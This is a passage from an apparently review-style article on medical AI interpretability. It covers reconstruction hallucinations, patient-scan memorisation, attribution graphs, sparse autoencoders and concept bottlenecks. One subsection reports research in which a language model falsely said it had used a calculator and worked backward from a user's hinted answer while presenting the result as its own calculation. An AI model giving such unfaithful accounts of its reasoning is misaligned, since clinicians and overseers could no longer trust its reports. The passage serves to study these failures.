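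Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because the measurement may have fixed the detail or the prior may be so strong that the model always supplies it. A model trained only on patients with a bright left pixel might return (9, 1) every time. Iagaru and colleagues warn that using variation between samples to judge confidence can therefore make a hallucination look like a high-confidence feature. They also prove that a method must get small details wrong for some patients if its images all fit the data and hardly differ from one another, while quite different realistic images would also fit.

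Noise makes this worse. In a toy experiment, Iagaru and colleagues trained networks to sharpen small pictures of handwritten digits, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. The network trained without noise made no false digits in its first 100 test images, but networks trained with noise did, and more noise led to more false digits. The gaps in the training data caused no false digits when the measurement was good enough to make up for them.

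### False lesions and missing ones

In *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?*, Khodakarami, Li and colleagues (2026) found that restoring detail to brain MRI scans erased real lesions more often than it added false ones. They took detailed scans of 29 people, on which an expert had marked 2,597 lesions, and blurred them to imitate the thick slices that clinics usually acquire. They then restored the detail with several methods and had a program look for the lesions. With the best method, ECLARE, the program missed 38% of the lesions it could find on the original scans when the images were restored from 5 mm slices, and 24% when they were restored from 3 mm slices. Most of the lost lesions were small, and there were few false lesions of any size.

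Restoration still gave better results than using the thick slices directly, so skipping it would not have helped a clinic find more lesions. The true losses may be larger, because the program found only 44% of lesions under 3 mm even on the original scans. ECLARE uses only the patient's own scan, whereas a diffusion model with a strong prior learned from thousands of other patients might add more to the image and erase less.

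Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration compared small patches of restored CT images with the same patches of full-quality images and flagged those that matched poorly at medium levels of detail. Their network was trained to restore images with a quarter of the usual resolution. In one example, it turned a single loop of bowel into two, an error nobody could have spotted without the original. Across 188 images from one patient, the method flagged 3.7% of patches in smooth images, the kind used in training, and 6.5% in sharper ones.

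They attribute the difference to the mismatch with the training data, but the results from their second network make this doubtful. They trained that network on sharp images, yet the method flagged 7.5% of its sharp patches and only 4.2% of its smooth ones, so sharp images may be harder to restore.

An image can look good and still contain misleading artefacts. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial tool, in accelerated brain MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of sequences, but 84.8% had new artefacts. In two patients, these could have been mistaken for disease in the temporal lobes, but other images from the same examinations showed that there was no lesion. Most of the artefacts were presumably less misleading, and the faster acquisition may have caused some of them. Reconstruction can also hide real abnormalities. *Triggering hallucinations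 in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces a knee case in which reconstruction removed the evidence of a torn meniscus.

Conventional noise-reduction software cannot recover unmeasured detail either. *Understanding Search and Decision Errors in Liver Metastasis Detection* (2026) describes a test in which 18 readers searched CT images for 36 artificial liver metastases. They did about as well with 25% less radiation, but worse with 50% less, even after conventional noise reduction. A generative model could make the half-dose images look much better, but it would still have to fill in the metastases hidden by noise from its learned prior.

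All these counts depend on the reference image, which can be wrong. *Maintaining SUV Accuracy in Low-Count PET with PETfectior* (2025) tested a denoising model on PET scans, which show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. Across 198 studies with 1,649 lesions, the denoised half-duration scans showed six lesions that the full-duration scans did not. At least some were real, and the patient's movement during the longer scan had hidden them. In the low-dose CT data used by *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026), the "true" image is another reconstruction, so calling a structure "false" means only that this reference does not support it.

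### Converting one kind of scan into another

When a hospital wants a CT scan for planning radiotherapy but has only an MRI scan, a model can generate the CT from the MRI. Suppose, again with two pixels, that the MRI values are fully measured as (9, 1) and the model outputs (3, 6) as the CT values. No scanner recorded anything about the CT values, not even their sum, so there is no measured component to separate out and no data for a consistency check. The patient's MRI influences the whole result, but only through relationships that the model learned from other people who had both scans.

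The relationships between different types of scan can be reliable. Bone, for example, has a fairly predictable place and shape on both MRI and CT. Even so, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports geometric distortion and lost detail in CT scans made from MRI. Conversion is riskier when the new scan would show something the original cannot. A model that generates a PET scan from an MRI scan has no measurement of the tracer, whereas a model that cleans up a short PET scan starts with some.

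One method in Khodakarami and colleagues' experiment could also use a detailed T1 scan, which shows the same brain with a different MRI contrast. It did no better than simple interpolation, apparently because small lesions often look the same as healthy tissue on T1. A model that had only the T1 scan would have had to guess where those lesions were.

Virtual staining is the same kind of conversion for microscope slides. Pathologists normally add dyes to tissue to make cells or particular proteins visible, but here a model predicts how an unstained slide would look with the dye. A cell's outline is usually visible before staining. If a protein leaves no visible sign in the unstained tissue, the model can only infer its colour from other patients' slides. A laboratory can sometimes check the prediction by staining the same slide afterwards.

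### Wholly synthetic images

Researchers also generate scans of patients who do not exist, mainly to share data or to train other models. Because these scans are not measured from a patient, tracing one means identifying the training images it came from.

A text prompt explains very little of a generated image. "Small pleural effusion on the left" may account for the fluid in a generated chest X-ray, but it doesn't specify the ribs or the size of the heart, which depend on the starting noise and the training data. Heat maps are harder to apply here than to a model that reads scans, because that model gives a single answer to explain, while a 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixel values, each built up over many steps. A map can show where the word "effusion" had the most effect, which a viewer could mostly guess, but it would not show which patients' effusions the model had learned from.

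A generative model can reproduce a particular patient's image from its training data. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on CT, MRI and X-ray images and generated as many images as each training set contained. They then used a separate network to compare the synthetic images with the originals, disregarding rotation, flipping and slight changes in contrast. On average, 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies, and 37.2% of the training data had been copied at least once. With 10,000 chest X-rays, 54.5% of the synthetic images were copies, and 32.6% of the training data had been copied.

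In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) found much less copying of chest X-rays. They planted an artificial mark in the training data and searched 30,000 generated images for it.

| Training images | Copies expected if the model reproduced all training images equally | Copies found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 875 | 34.3 | 47 |
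| 1,750 | 17.1 | 5 |
| 3,500 | 8.6 | 1 |
| 7,001 | 4.3 | 0 |

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Dar and colleagues searched for copies of any training image, while Dombrowski and Kainz followed only the marked material and could have missed copies of other X-rays. Dombrowski and Kainz's own indicator suggested that the model trained on 7,001 images could still memorise. Compared with a person's judgement on X-rays, the matching network used by Dar and colleagues caught 83.3% of copies and wrongly flagged 5.8% of new images.

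More worryingly, Dombrowski and Kainz found that when the artificial mark was rare, their models generally either left it out or reproduced the whole training image that contained it. The models began to add the mark to new images only when several training images had it. If models handle a real rare disease the same way, a synthetic scan that shows the disease may be one identifiable person's scan, and a label marking the image as synthetic would not reveal that.

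Unusual prompts increase the risk because they can lead a model to reproduce a particular training image. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, studied prompts from a large public collection of chest X-ray reports and found that the words contributing most to memorisation were the markers that replaced personal details. A physician reading such a prompt for its medical content would probably skip over these markers.

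Finding a copy of a synthetic image in the training data is the most specific attribution available, since it identifies a named file. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because a memorised image can be a different picture of the same person, which a search for duplicates may miss (*LCMem*, 2025). This matters especially for brain scans. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites work that re-identified people from their brain anatomy with 100% accuracy. Only someone who holds the training images can run these searches, and hospitals often generate synthetic scans to avoid sharing the originals.

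## Tracing an output through the model's internal computation

Heat maps and written reasoning can both misrepresent how a model reached an output, whereas the model's internal computation is the process that produced it. Anyone who runs an open model can record every number in that computation, but the numbers are hard to interpret because a single answer takes billions of operations and hardly any of the intermediate results have an obvious meaning.

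Some attempts to read a model's internal computation are deliberately coarse. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) maps where five language models store knowledge about patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs, using methods such as removing whole layers. Such a map describes a model in general, but explaining one dose or diagnosis requires identifying much smaller parts, and only those that were active in that case.

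### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious place to start is with neurons, the units of each layer's feed-forward network. A neuron's activity for each token is a single number. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes tracing harder than if each neuron responded to a single concept, such as pregnancy or kidney disease. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) says this is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept has to be spread over many neurons.

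Suppose a model has two neurons to represent three concepts. Pregnancy produces the activity (1, 0), kidney disease produces (0, 1) and a rash produces (0.6, 0.8). If the first neuron's activity is 0.6, that neuron alone doesn't show whether the text concerns pregnancy or a rash. The activity of both neurons is still ambiguous, because (0.6, 0.8) could mean a rash or a combination of pregnancy at 0.6 strength and kidney disease at 0.8.

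### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that makes this kind of choice systematically. It rewrites the model's activity as a sum of features, each with its own fixed pattern:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers for one token at one layer, $d_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active that feature is (never below zero) and $b$ is a constant. Researchers train the autoencoder on activity recorded from many texts, commonly by minimising

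$$\Bigl\lVert x - b - \sum_i f_i d_i \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, weighted by $\lambda$, so most features stay at zero for any one token. In the example, the rash feature accounts for (0.6, 0.8) with a total activity of 1, while the mixture of pregnancy and kidney disease needs 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the autoencoder would activate the rash feature. That would be a mistake if the patient was pregnant and had kidney disease. Real models use thousands of numbers per token, which leaves more room for the patterns to differ, but a low-activity decomposition can still be wrong.

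The features come out of training without names. To label one, researchers read the passages in which it is most active. If nearly all of the passages discuss one disease, researchers name the feature after that disease, though it may respond to something else the passages have in common.

### Building an attribution graph

A list of active features shows what the model represented, but not how that led to the output. To trace those steps, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a readable replacement for part of the model. They trained a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. It receives the same input as a feed-forward network and learns to imitate the network's output using a small number of active features. In their version, a feature can contribute to every later layer. Their largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024,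 had 30 million features. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts, after the researchers had excluded the easiest ones.

To study one output, researchers make the replacement model match the original exactly on that prompt by copying the original's attention weights and adding an error term wherever the replacement is off. The two models then give the same output, but as with ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS, they may still work differently.

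The attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected replacement. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation in this case and $w_{s \to t}$ is its effective connection to the target, added up over all the direct routes between them. Because the researchers hold the attention weights fixed, the edges into a feature simply sum to its total input.

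Suppose a pregnancy feature has an activation of 5 and a connection of 0.6 to a feature for some complication of pregnancy, and a high-blood-pressure feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to the same feature. Each edge is the activation multiplied by the connection, so the edges are 3 and 2, and the complication feature receives a total of 5. If the patient were not pregnant, the pregnancy feature's activation would be zero and so would its edge, even though the connection would still exist. The graph therefore describes this particular case, which is one of the four conditions for a genuine pathway.

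Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. Pruning makes the graph easier to read but less complete. The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the pruned graph accounts for. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one graph tracing how a model completed an acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
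| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then sort the remaining features by hand into groups with similar roles. To test the resulting graph, they suppress one group in the original model, often by setting its features to the opposite of their original values, and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph implies. Across many pairs of features, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The graph is therefore a good guide for choosing where to intervene, but it is not accurate enough to replace the intervention.

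### The preeclampsia case

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to a short medical case. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine), both of which point to preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

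The word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt, but features that respond to it were active. In the graph, the pregnancy features contributed most to these preeclampsia features, followed by the blood-pressure features, and features for the other findings contributed less. The preeclampsia features promoted features for visual problems and proteinuria. Another group of active features represented gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can also cause pain in that part of the abdomen.

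When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms became less active, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite. Decreased appetite is a common symptom of gallbladder and bile-duct disease, the other diagnosis in the graph, so this change is better evidence than a change to an arbitrary answer would have been. A heat map might have shown that the pregnancy and the blood pressure mattered, but not the diagnosis that connected them to the question about vision.

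After answering, the model wrote that the presentation strongly suggested preeclampsia. This statement came too late to have caused the answer, but the graph and the suppression test support it as a description of the model's process.

A heart-failure example was harder to interpret. The patient was a 45-year-old man with a month of worsening fatigue and breathlessness, whose ankles swelled by evening. The model suggested asking about chest pain. As a cardiologist might expect, features for swollen ankles and shortness of breath contributed to heart-failure features. But the graph also contained features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and these received only weak input from the listed symptoms.

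Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell the two conditions apart. Lindsey and colleagues could not determine from the graph whether the model had compared the conditions in this way, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced its answer, though its written rationale mentioned both the effect on diagnosis and the danger. In another case, involving a sudden headache at the gym, features for meningitis were active although meningitis was not a likely diagnosis.

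The researchers describe the preeclampsia case as simple, with textbook symptoms, and warn against taking it as a reason to trust medical answers without human experts. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. An investigator would usually have an ambiguous case with a wrong answer, which may well be harder to trace.

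### Checking written reasoning against the computation

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with its internal computation on arithmetic problems. One problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that the model found it by taking the square root of 64, as it had written. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

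They then gave the model the cosine problem again, adding that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The problem's last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, the model divided the user's 4 by 5 and reported the result, 0.8, as the cosine. A reader would have thought the model had calculated its way to 4, when it had worked backward from the user's answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division made the model less likely to write 0.8.

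As a further check, the researchers varied the number the user suggested. The model's working on the cosine problem always ended at that number, but on the square-root problem it reached the correct answer every time.

In a clinical equivalent, a referral letter would name a diagnosis and the model would write an assessment that leads to it. An investigator could expose this by changing the diagnosis in the letter, without looking inside the model. A graph would also show where in the reasoning the letter had its effect. It might reveal an influence that nobody had thought to vary, but this experiment is weak evidence for that because the researchers already suspected the hint. Their graphs also did not explain why the model used the hint.

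### One feature behind contradictory answers

A question's wording can affect a model's answer in ways that a written explanation is unlikely to mention. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tests whether vision-language models contradict themselves when someone rephrases a question about a chest X-ray. For example, a model might say that an image shows no pneumothorax but then agree that it shows a collapsed lung, which is the same condition. The dataset contains 26,850 questions and 92,856 rephrasings that keep the meaning. Across nine models, the rate of changed answers ranged from 3% to 37%.

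To look for a cause, they applied a sparse autoencoder to layer 17 of the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which about 77 were active for each token. They compared the features before and after rephrasing in 158 cases where the answer clearly changed. Feature 3818 consistently showed one of the largest differences, and it seemed to respond to how formal the question was.

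| Question | Activity of feature 3818 |
| --- | --- |
| "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" | 342 |
| "Is cardiomegaly present?" | 312 |
| "Any evidence of X here?" | 68 |
| "Big heart?" | 23 |

When the feature was active, the model was more likely to answer no. But "formality" may be too simple a label for the feature. It was also nearly inactive for "Can you see X?" and "Does this show X?", which are not slang, and the questions differ in grammar and length as well as tone.

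The researchers then removed the feature's contribution to the change. They subtracted the difference in its activity, multiplied by its pattern, from the model's internal activity for the rephrased question:

$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{rephrased}} - \Delta f_{3818}\, d_{3818}$$

They measured the effect on the decision margin, which is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". On average, the subtraction reversed 44.8% of the margin shift caused by rephrasing, but it restored the original answer in only 23 of the 158 cases (15%). A partial reversal may not be enough to change the answer. For example, if rephrasing moves the margin from −1 to 2, reversing 45% of that shift brings it back to 0.65, and the model still answers "yes".

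Switching the feature off for every question reduced the rate of changed answers on one dataset from 15.6% to 10.8%, but accuracy also fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Switching off random features had no effect. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the problem, but switching off each of four other features with large differences also reduced the rate by at least 18%. Rewriting every question in a standard form reduced the rate to 12.4% with a smaller loss of accuracy. This remedy is much simpler, and a hospital could use it without access to the model's internals.

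A model can also give consistent answers without relying on the scan. On questions about whether a finding was present, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma changed its answer about half as often as the smaller version. But when the image was blank, it gave the same answer to 85% of questions, compared with 66% for the smaller version. Switching off feature 3818 avoided this drawback, slightly reducing the share of answers that stayed the same without the image.

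### Information that does not reach the answer

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading a model's internal activity helps to correct its mistakes. The researchers used 400 short cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an emergency in pregnancy. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open general-purpose model, detected 65 of the hazards (45%). The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to predict whether physicians had labeled a case hazardous. Given one hazardous and one harmless case at random, the probe would score the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. The researchers call the 53-point difference between this figure and the model's detection rate a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

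The true gap is probably much smaller. The researchers counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained a phrase from a list, such as "call your doctor", so they missed equivalent advice that was worded differently. With a better list, the model detected 73% of hazards and the gap fell to 25 points. The two percentages also measure different things, since one is based on ranking pairs of cases and the other is the share of hazards detected.

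Another problem is that a single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell the written cases from the real ones would score about 83% on the same measure. The actual probe scored 96% at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so it may have relied heavily on the wording of the cases. A probe can show that information is present in the model's activity, but not that the model uses it to write the answer.

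The attempts to correct the model are informative regardless of the size of the gap. The table shows how many missed hazards each method corrected and how many correct detections it undid.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing medical concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting 20 sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
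| Adding a correction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a correction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Steerling-8B is a separate model built around readable concepts, and changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones. The other three rows concern Qwen. The corrections in the last two rows push the model's activity in the direction that separates detected hazards from missed ones. The best correction fixed 24% of the missed hazards, but only at high strength. At a tenth of that strength, it fixed five wrong answers but made five correct ones wrong. The researchers appear to have calculated the direction from the same cases on which they tested it, so the correction might do worse on new patients. The comparison also leaves out any new false alarms among the harmless cases.

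The failure of the sparse autoencoder is weak evidence against such tools in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on about 63,000 tokens from the 400 cases. An average of 1,455 features were active for each token, compared with 77 in the MedGemma study. With so many active, a single feature is less likely to represent a single concept. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change.

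*Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Patil, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) argues that the internal mechanisms of language models must be understood before their clinical use is legitimate. The triage results suggest that this understanding would not be enough to make the models safe, because a person may find a signal inside the model and still be unable to use it to correct the output. Basu and colleagues propose using the probe as a separate alarm that refers doubtful cases to a person, which would require the probe to be accurate but would not require an explanation of the model's answer.

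### What the graphs leave out

The preeclampsia experiment gives good evidence that one intermediate step caused the output. It is much less certain that the graph includes everything that mattered. The error terms stand for computation that the transcoder did not reproduce, and they have no readable meaning. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace a model's refusal of a request with scrambled spelling and capitals to its source, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Clinical notes full of abbreviations and typing errors might cause similar trouble.

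A larger omission is that the graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the token it came from. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model which year the Second World War ended, with three options, and it correctly chose B. The graph showed little more than that the model answered "B" because a feature marked the text after "(B)". It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Many medical tests of written reasoning use multiple-choice questions, so the graphs may be least helpful for the kind of question that researchers have studied most.

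In Xu's apixaban case, a graph might show that the dose depended on a misleading passage from a retrieval program, but not why the model used that passage instead of the creatinine result. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and add this information to the graphs.

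Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be what explains an output. Someone investigating the apixaban error might need to know why features for the lower dose were inactive, and would have to guess which of millions of inactive features to add to the graph. Comparing the graph with one for a similar patient for whom the model gave the right dose would narrow the search.

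Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a language model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, and that several combinations of them may each be enough to produce it. They compare the model to a jury whose members change every day and work from notes left by earlier members. There may therefore be no single pathway to find. As with the three apixaban criteria, suppressing one mechanism may leave the output unchanged, even if that mechanism contributed to it.

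Queloz and Beckmann would base trust on whether sound mechanisms reliably activate and control the output. A hospital might find evidence of this more useful than a diagram of how the model produced one answer, though it would not show how the model reached its output for a particular patient.

### Labels, cost and access

A clinician could not read a raw attribution graph, which often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning. To make the simple diagram of the preeclampsia case, researchers labelled the features and decided which ones to group. A full annotation can take a researcher one to two hours.

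Language models can now do some of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label and group the features, at a cost of about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. They tested it on 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and it identified the intermediate step (here, Texas) in 97. On automatic measures, its groups were at least as easy to interpret as those made by people. However, the traced model had only about 2 billion parameters. The labels were also too coarse to capture how it did arithmetic, which would be a serious limitation when tracing a dose that depends on a calculation of kidney function.

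Tracing an output takes more work when the input includes an image. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the general-purpose counterpart of the smaller MedGemma. Producing a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100, a high-end AI processor. Working out what the graph's roughly 1,000 features responded to took a further 20 processor-hours, and training the transcoders had already taken about 60 hours on eight processors. Human experts then had to label and group the features.

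In one of the researchers' examples, the model was given an image of a hand with six fingers. Features for "hand" strongly activated features for "five", which outweighed the visual evidence for six. A model might miss unusual anatomy on a scan in the same way. Such an error could be difficult to trace, because the researchers interpreted visual features with the help of attention maps, which sometimes failed to pick out the relevant part of the image.

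At these prices, a hospital could afford to investigate one serious injury but not to trace every note. Access to the model is the harder obstacle, because tracing requires its parameters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes free software for building graphs of popular open models. The supported models listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs, are small, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Only the developer can build the graph for a closed commercial model, so a hospital whose commercial model recommended the wrong dose of apixaban would have to ask the developer to trace the error and could not repeat the analysis itself.

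## Models designed to expose their reasoning steps

Tracing an answer through a finished model takes hours and requires access to the model's parameters, and the result is still incomplete. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty to standard training, which rewards only good predictions. Such training doesn't encourage a model to compute with units that a person would recognise, so the structure that researchers look for afterwards may not exist. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends making the model readable from the start instead. Developers of generative models have tried to do this by passing the output through named concepts, tying the reasoning to accepted medical knowledge, and handing calculations to ordinary software.

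### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, one network scores the input on a list of concepts that people have named, and a second model computes the answer from those scores alone. For a chest X-ray, the concepts might include "enlarged heart" and "fluid around the lungs", and the answer might be heart failure. A radiologist who disagrees with a score can change it and see whether the answer changes.

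A concept's score can carry information that its name does not describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the first network scores "enlarged heart" at 0.90 for most patients who have one, but at 0.93 if the image came from a portable scanner, which hospitals use for sicker patients. The second model can use that small difference to predict heart failure. A radiologist would read both scores as "the heart is enlarged" and not know that the type of scanner had affected the prediction.

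*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's score for it, $Y$ is the correct answer, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The model's score reveals more about the answer than the concept itself does.

The risk of leakage depends partly on training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the second model: on the true concept labels, on the first network's scores, or jointly with the first network. Joint training favors scores that carry any information useful to the second model. Rounding each score to yes or no would remove the difference between 0.90 and 0.93, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage still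 occurs.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it does not make the answers worse. In its example, a model classifies someone as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Changing a concept's score and watching the output may not expose the problem either, because the score does affect the output even though the concept's name misdescribes what it represents.

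A better test is to shuffle the concept labels before training, so that they carry no information about the images. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this test to several designs, using small everyday photographs in 100 categories, where chance is 1%. Two designs stayed at or near chance, and another reached 5%. A fourth, LF-CBM, was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with the true ones, so its accuracy barely depended on what the concepts meant.

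A low leakage score does not by itself show that a model bases its answers on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), ECBM had by far the lowest leakage of the designs, but it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Designs that store more information per concept can recover some of the accuracy lost by restricting the model to a short list of concepts, but according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), they also tend to leak more.

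### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, applies the idea to generated text. Software labelled passages of its training text with about 33,000 concepts, which cover subjects from medicine to law as well as features of style such as sarcasm. The model's layers compute a list of numbers $h$ for each token in much the usual way, and a concept module then splits the list into three parts:

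$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the contribution of the named concepts and $\hat{u}$ is that of about 100,000 further concepts that the model formed during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The score for a possible output token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y) = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

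$W_y$ is the model's list of numbers for that token, and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the three terms for the token "2.5" were 3, 2 and 1, its score would be 6, and a user could break down the 3 by named concept. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

The sum is always exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Even if the concepts were meaningless, the residual would make up the difference and the output would be the same. The developers therefore dropped the residual at random during training to discourage the model from relying on it. In the finished model, concepts supplied 87.6% of the total contribution on average, counting positive and negative contributions alike. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much of an output a clinician could interpret.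 Interpreting an unnamed concept is still post-hoc explanation, because someone has to look at the words it promotes and guess what they have in common.

Removing the residual would raise the figure to 100%, but the developers kept it because trial models without it were noticeably less capable. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that removing the residual from the finished model only slightly affects its scores on several benchmarks. These results need not conflict, since the trial models were much smaller.

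Even a perfect set of concepts would explain only the last step, from $h$ to the token scores. The layers that compute $h$ are as hard to interpret as any other model's, so a user could see that "kidney disease" raised the score for "2.5" but not why that concept was active. The concepts are also topics rather than rules, so their contributions, like Shapley values, would not show whether the model required one apixaban criterion or two.

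Leakage is a risk here too. For much of training, the developers sometimes replaced the model's concept scores with the true labels, partly to prevent leakage. They phased this out before training ended because no labels are available in normal use. None of their four interpretability measures tests for leakage as directly as shuffling the labels does.

The loss in accuracy is hard to isolate. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven general benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Training those models took 2 to 16 times as much computation, which could explain much of the gap. When the developers trained small models with and without the concept module, they found only a small and fairly constant penalty.

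On the 400 triage cases described earlier, Basu and colleagues found that Steerling-8B detected 35% of hazards and correctly cleared 70% of harmless cases, compared with 45% and 84% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The models also differ in their training, and the researchers' list of phrases undercounted detections, so this comparison also doesn't isolate how much the readable design reduces performance. But a model with readable parts can still perform poorly at triage, and changing the relevant concepts did not reliably correct Steerling-8B's mistakes.

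### Paths through medical knowledge

Another approach ties each step of written reasoning to an accepted medical fact. A knowledge graph stores these facts as links between items, for example from preeclampsia to visual disturbances. Software can identify the findings in a question, search the graph for chains of links that connect them to an answer, and discard irrelevant chains. A person or program can then check each remaining link.

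Developers often use medical knowledge graphs to prepare training examples. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how MedReason draws on these graphs and has a strong language model write out the reasoning, from which another model learns. DiagnoseGPT instead follows a fixed sequence of diagnostic stages, from summarising the symptoms to inferring the disease. DiReCT, a dataset of clinical notes, includes physicians' links between observations and diagnoses, so researchers can compare a model's steps with the physicians' reasoning.

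A valid chain of reasoning may not be the one the model used. When developers already know the correct answer, a search can find a chain that leads to it, whether or not anyone would have reasoned that way. A model trained on such chains learns to write similar ones, but it may still recognise the answer directly from the question. In the preeclampsia case, the chain from pregnancy and high blood pressure through preeclampsia to visual disturbances is medically sound, but only suppressing the preeclampsia features showed that the model's answer had depended on the middle step.

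Whether a path is judged valid also depends on the reviewer or reference used to check it. *MedG–KRP* (Rosenbaum, Jiang et al., 2024) asked three language models for the causes and effects of 20 medical conditions and built 60 graphs from the answers. GPT-4's graphs ranked highest when medical students reviewed them but lowest when compared with BIOS, a large biomedical knowledge graph. Those from PalmyraMed, a specialised medical model, ranked lowest with the students and highest against BIOS. A link may be missing from the reference graph because it is false or because nobody has added it. *MedG–KRP* suggests treating the graphs as proxies for the models' internal knowledge, but a model's answer to "does A cause B?" is also an output, and the model may not use that link when it diagnoses a patient.

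### Rewarding reasoning that cites the case

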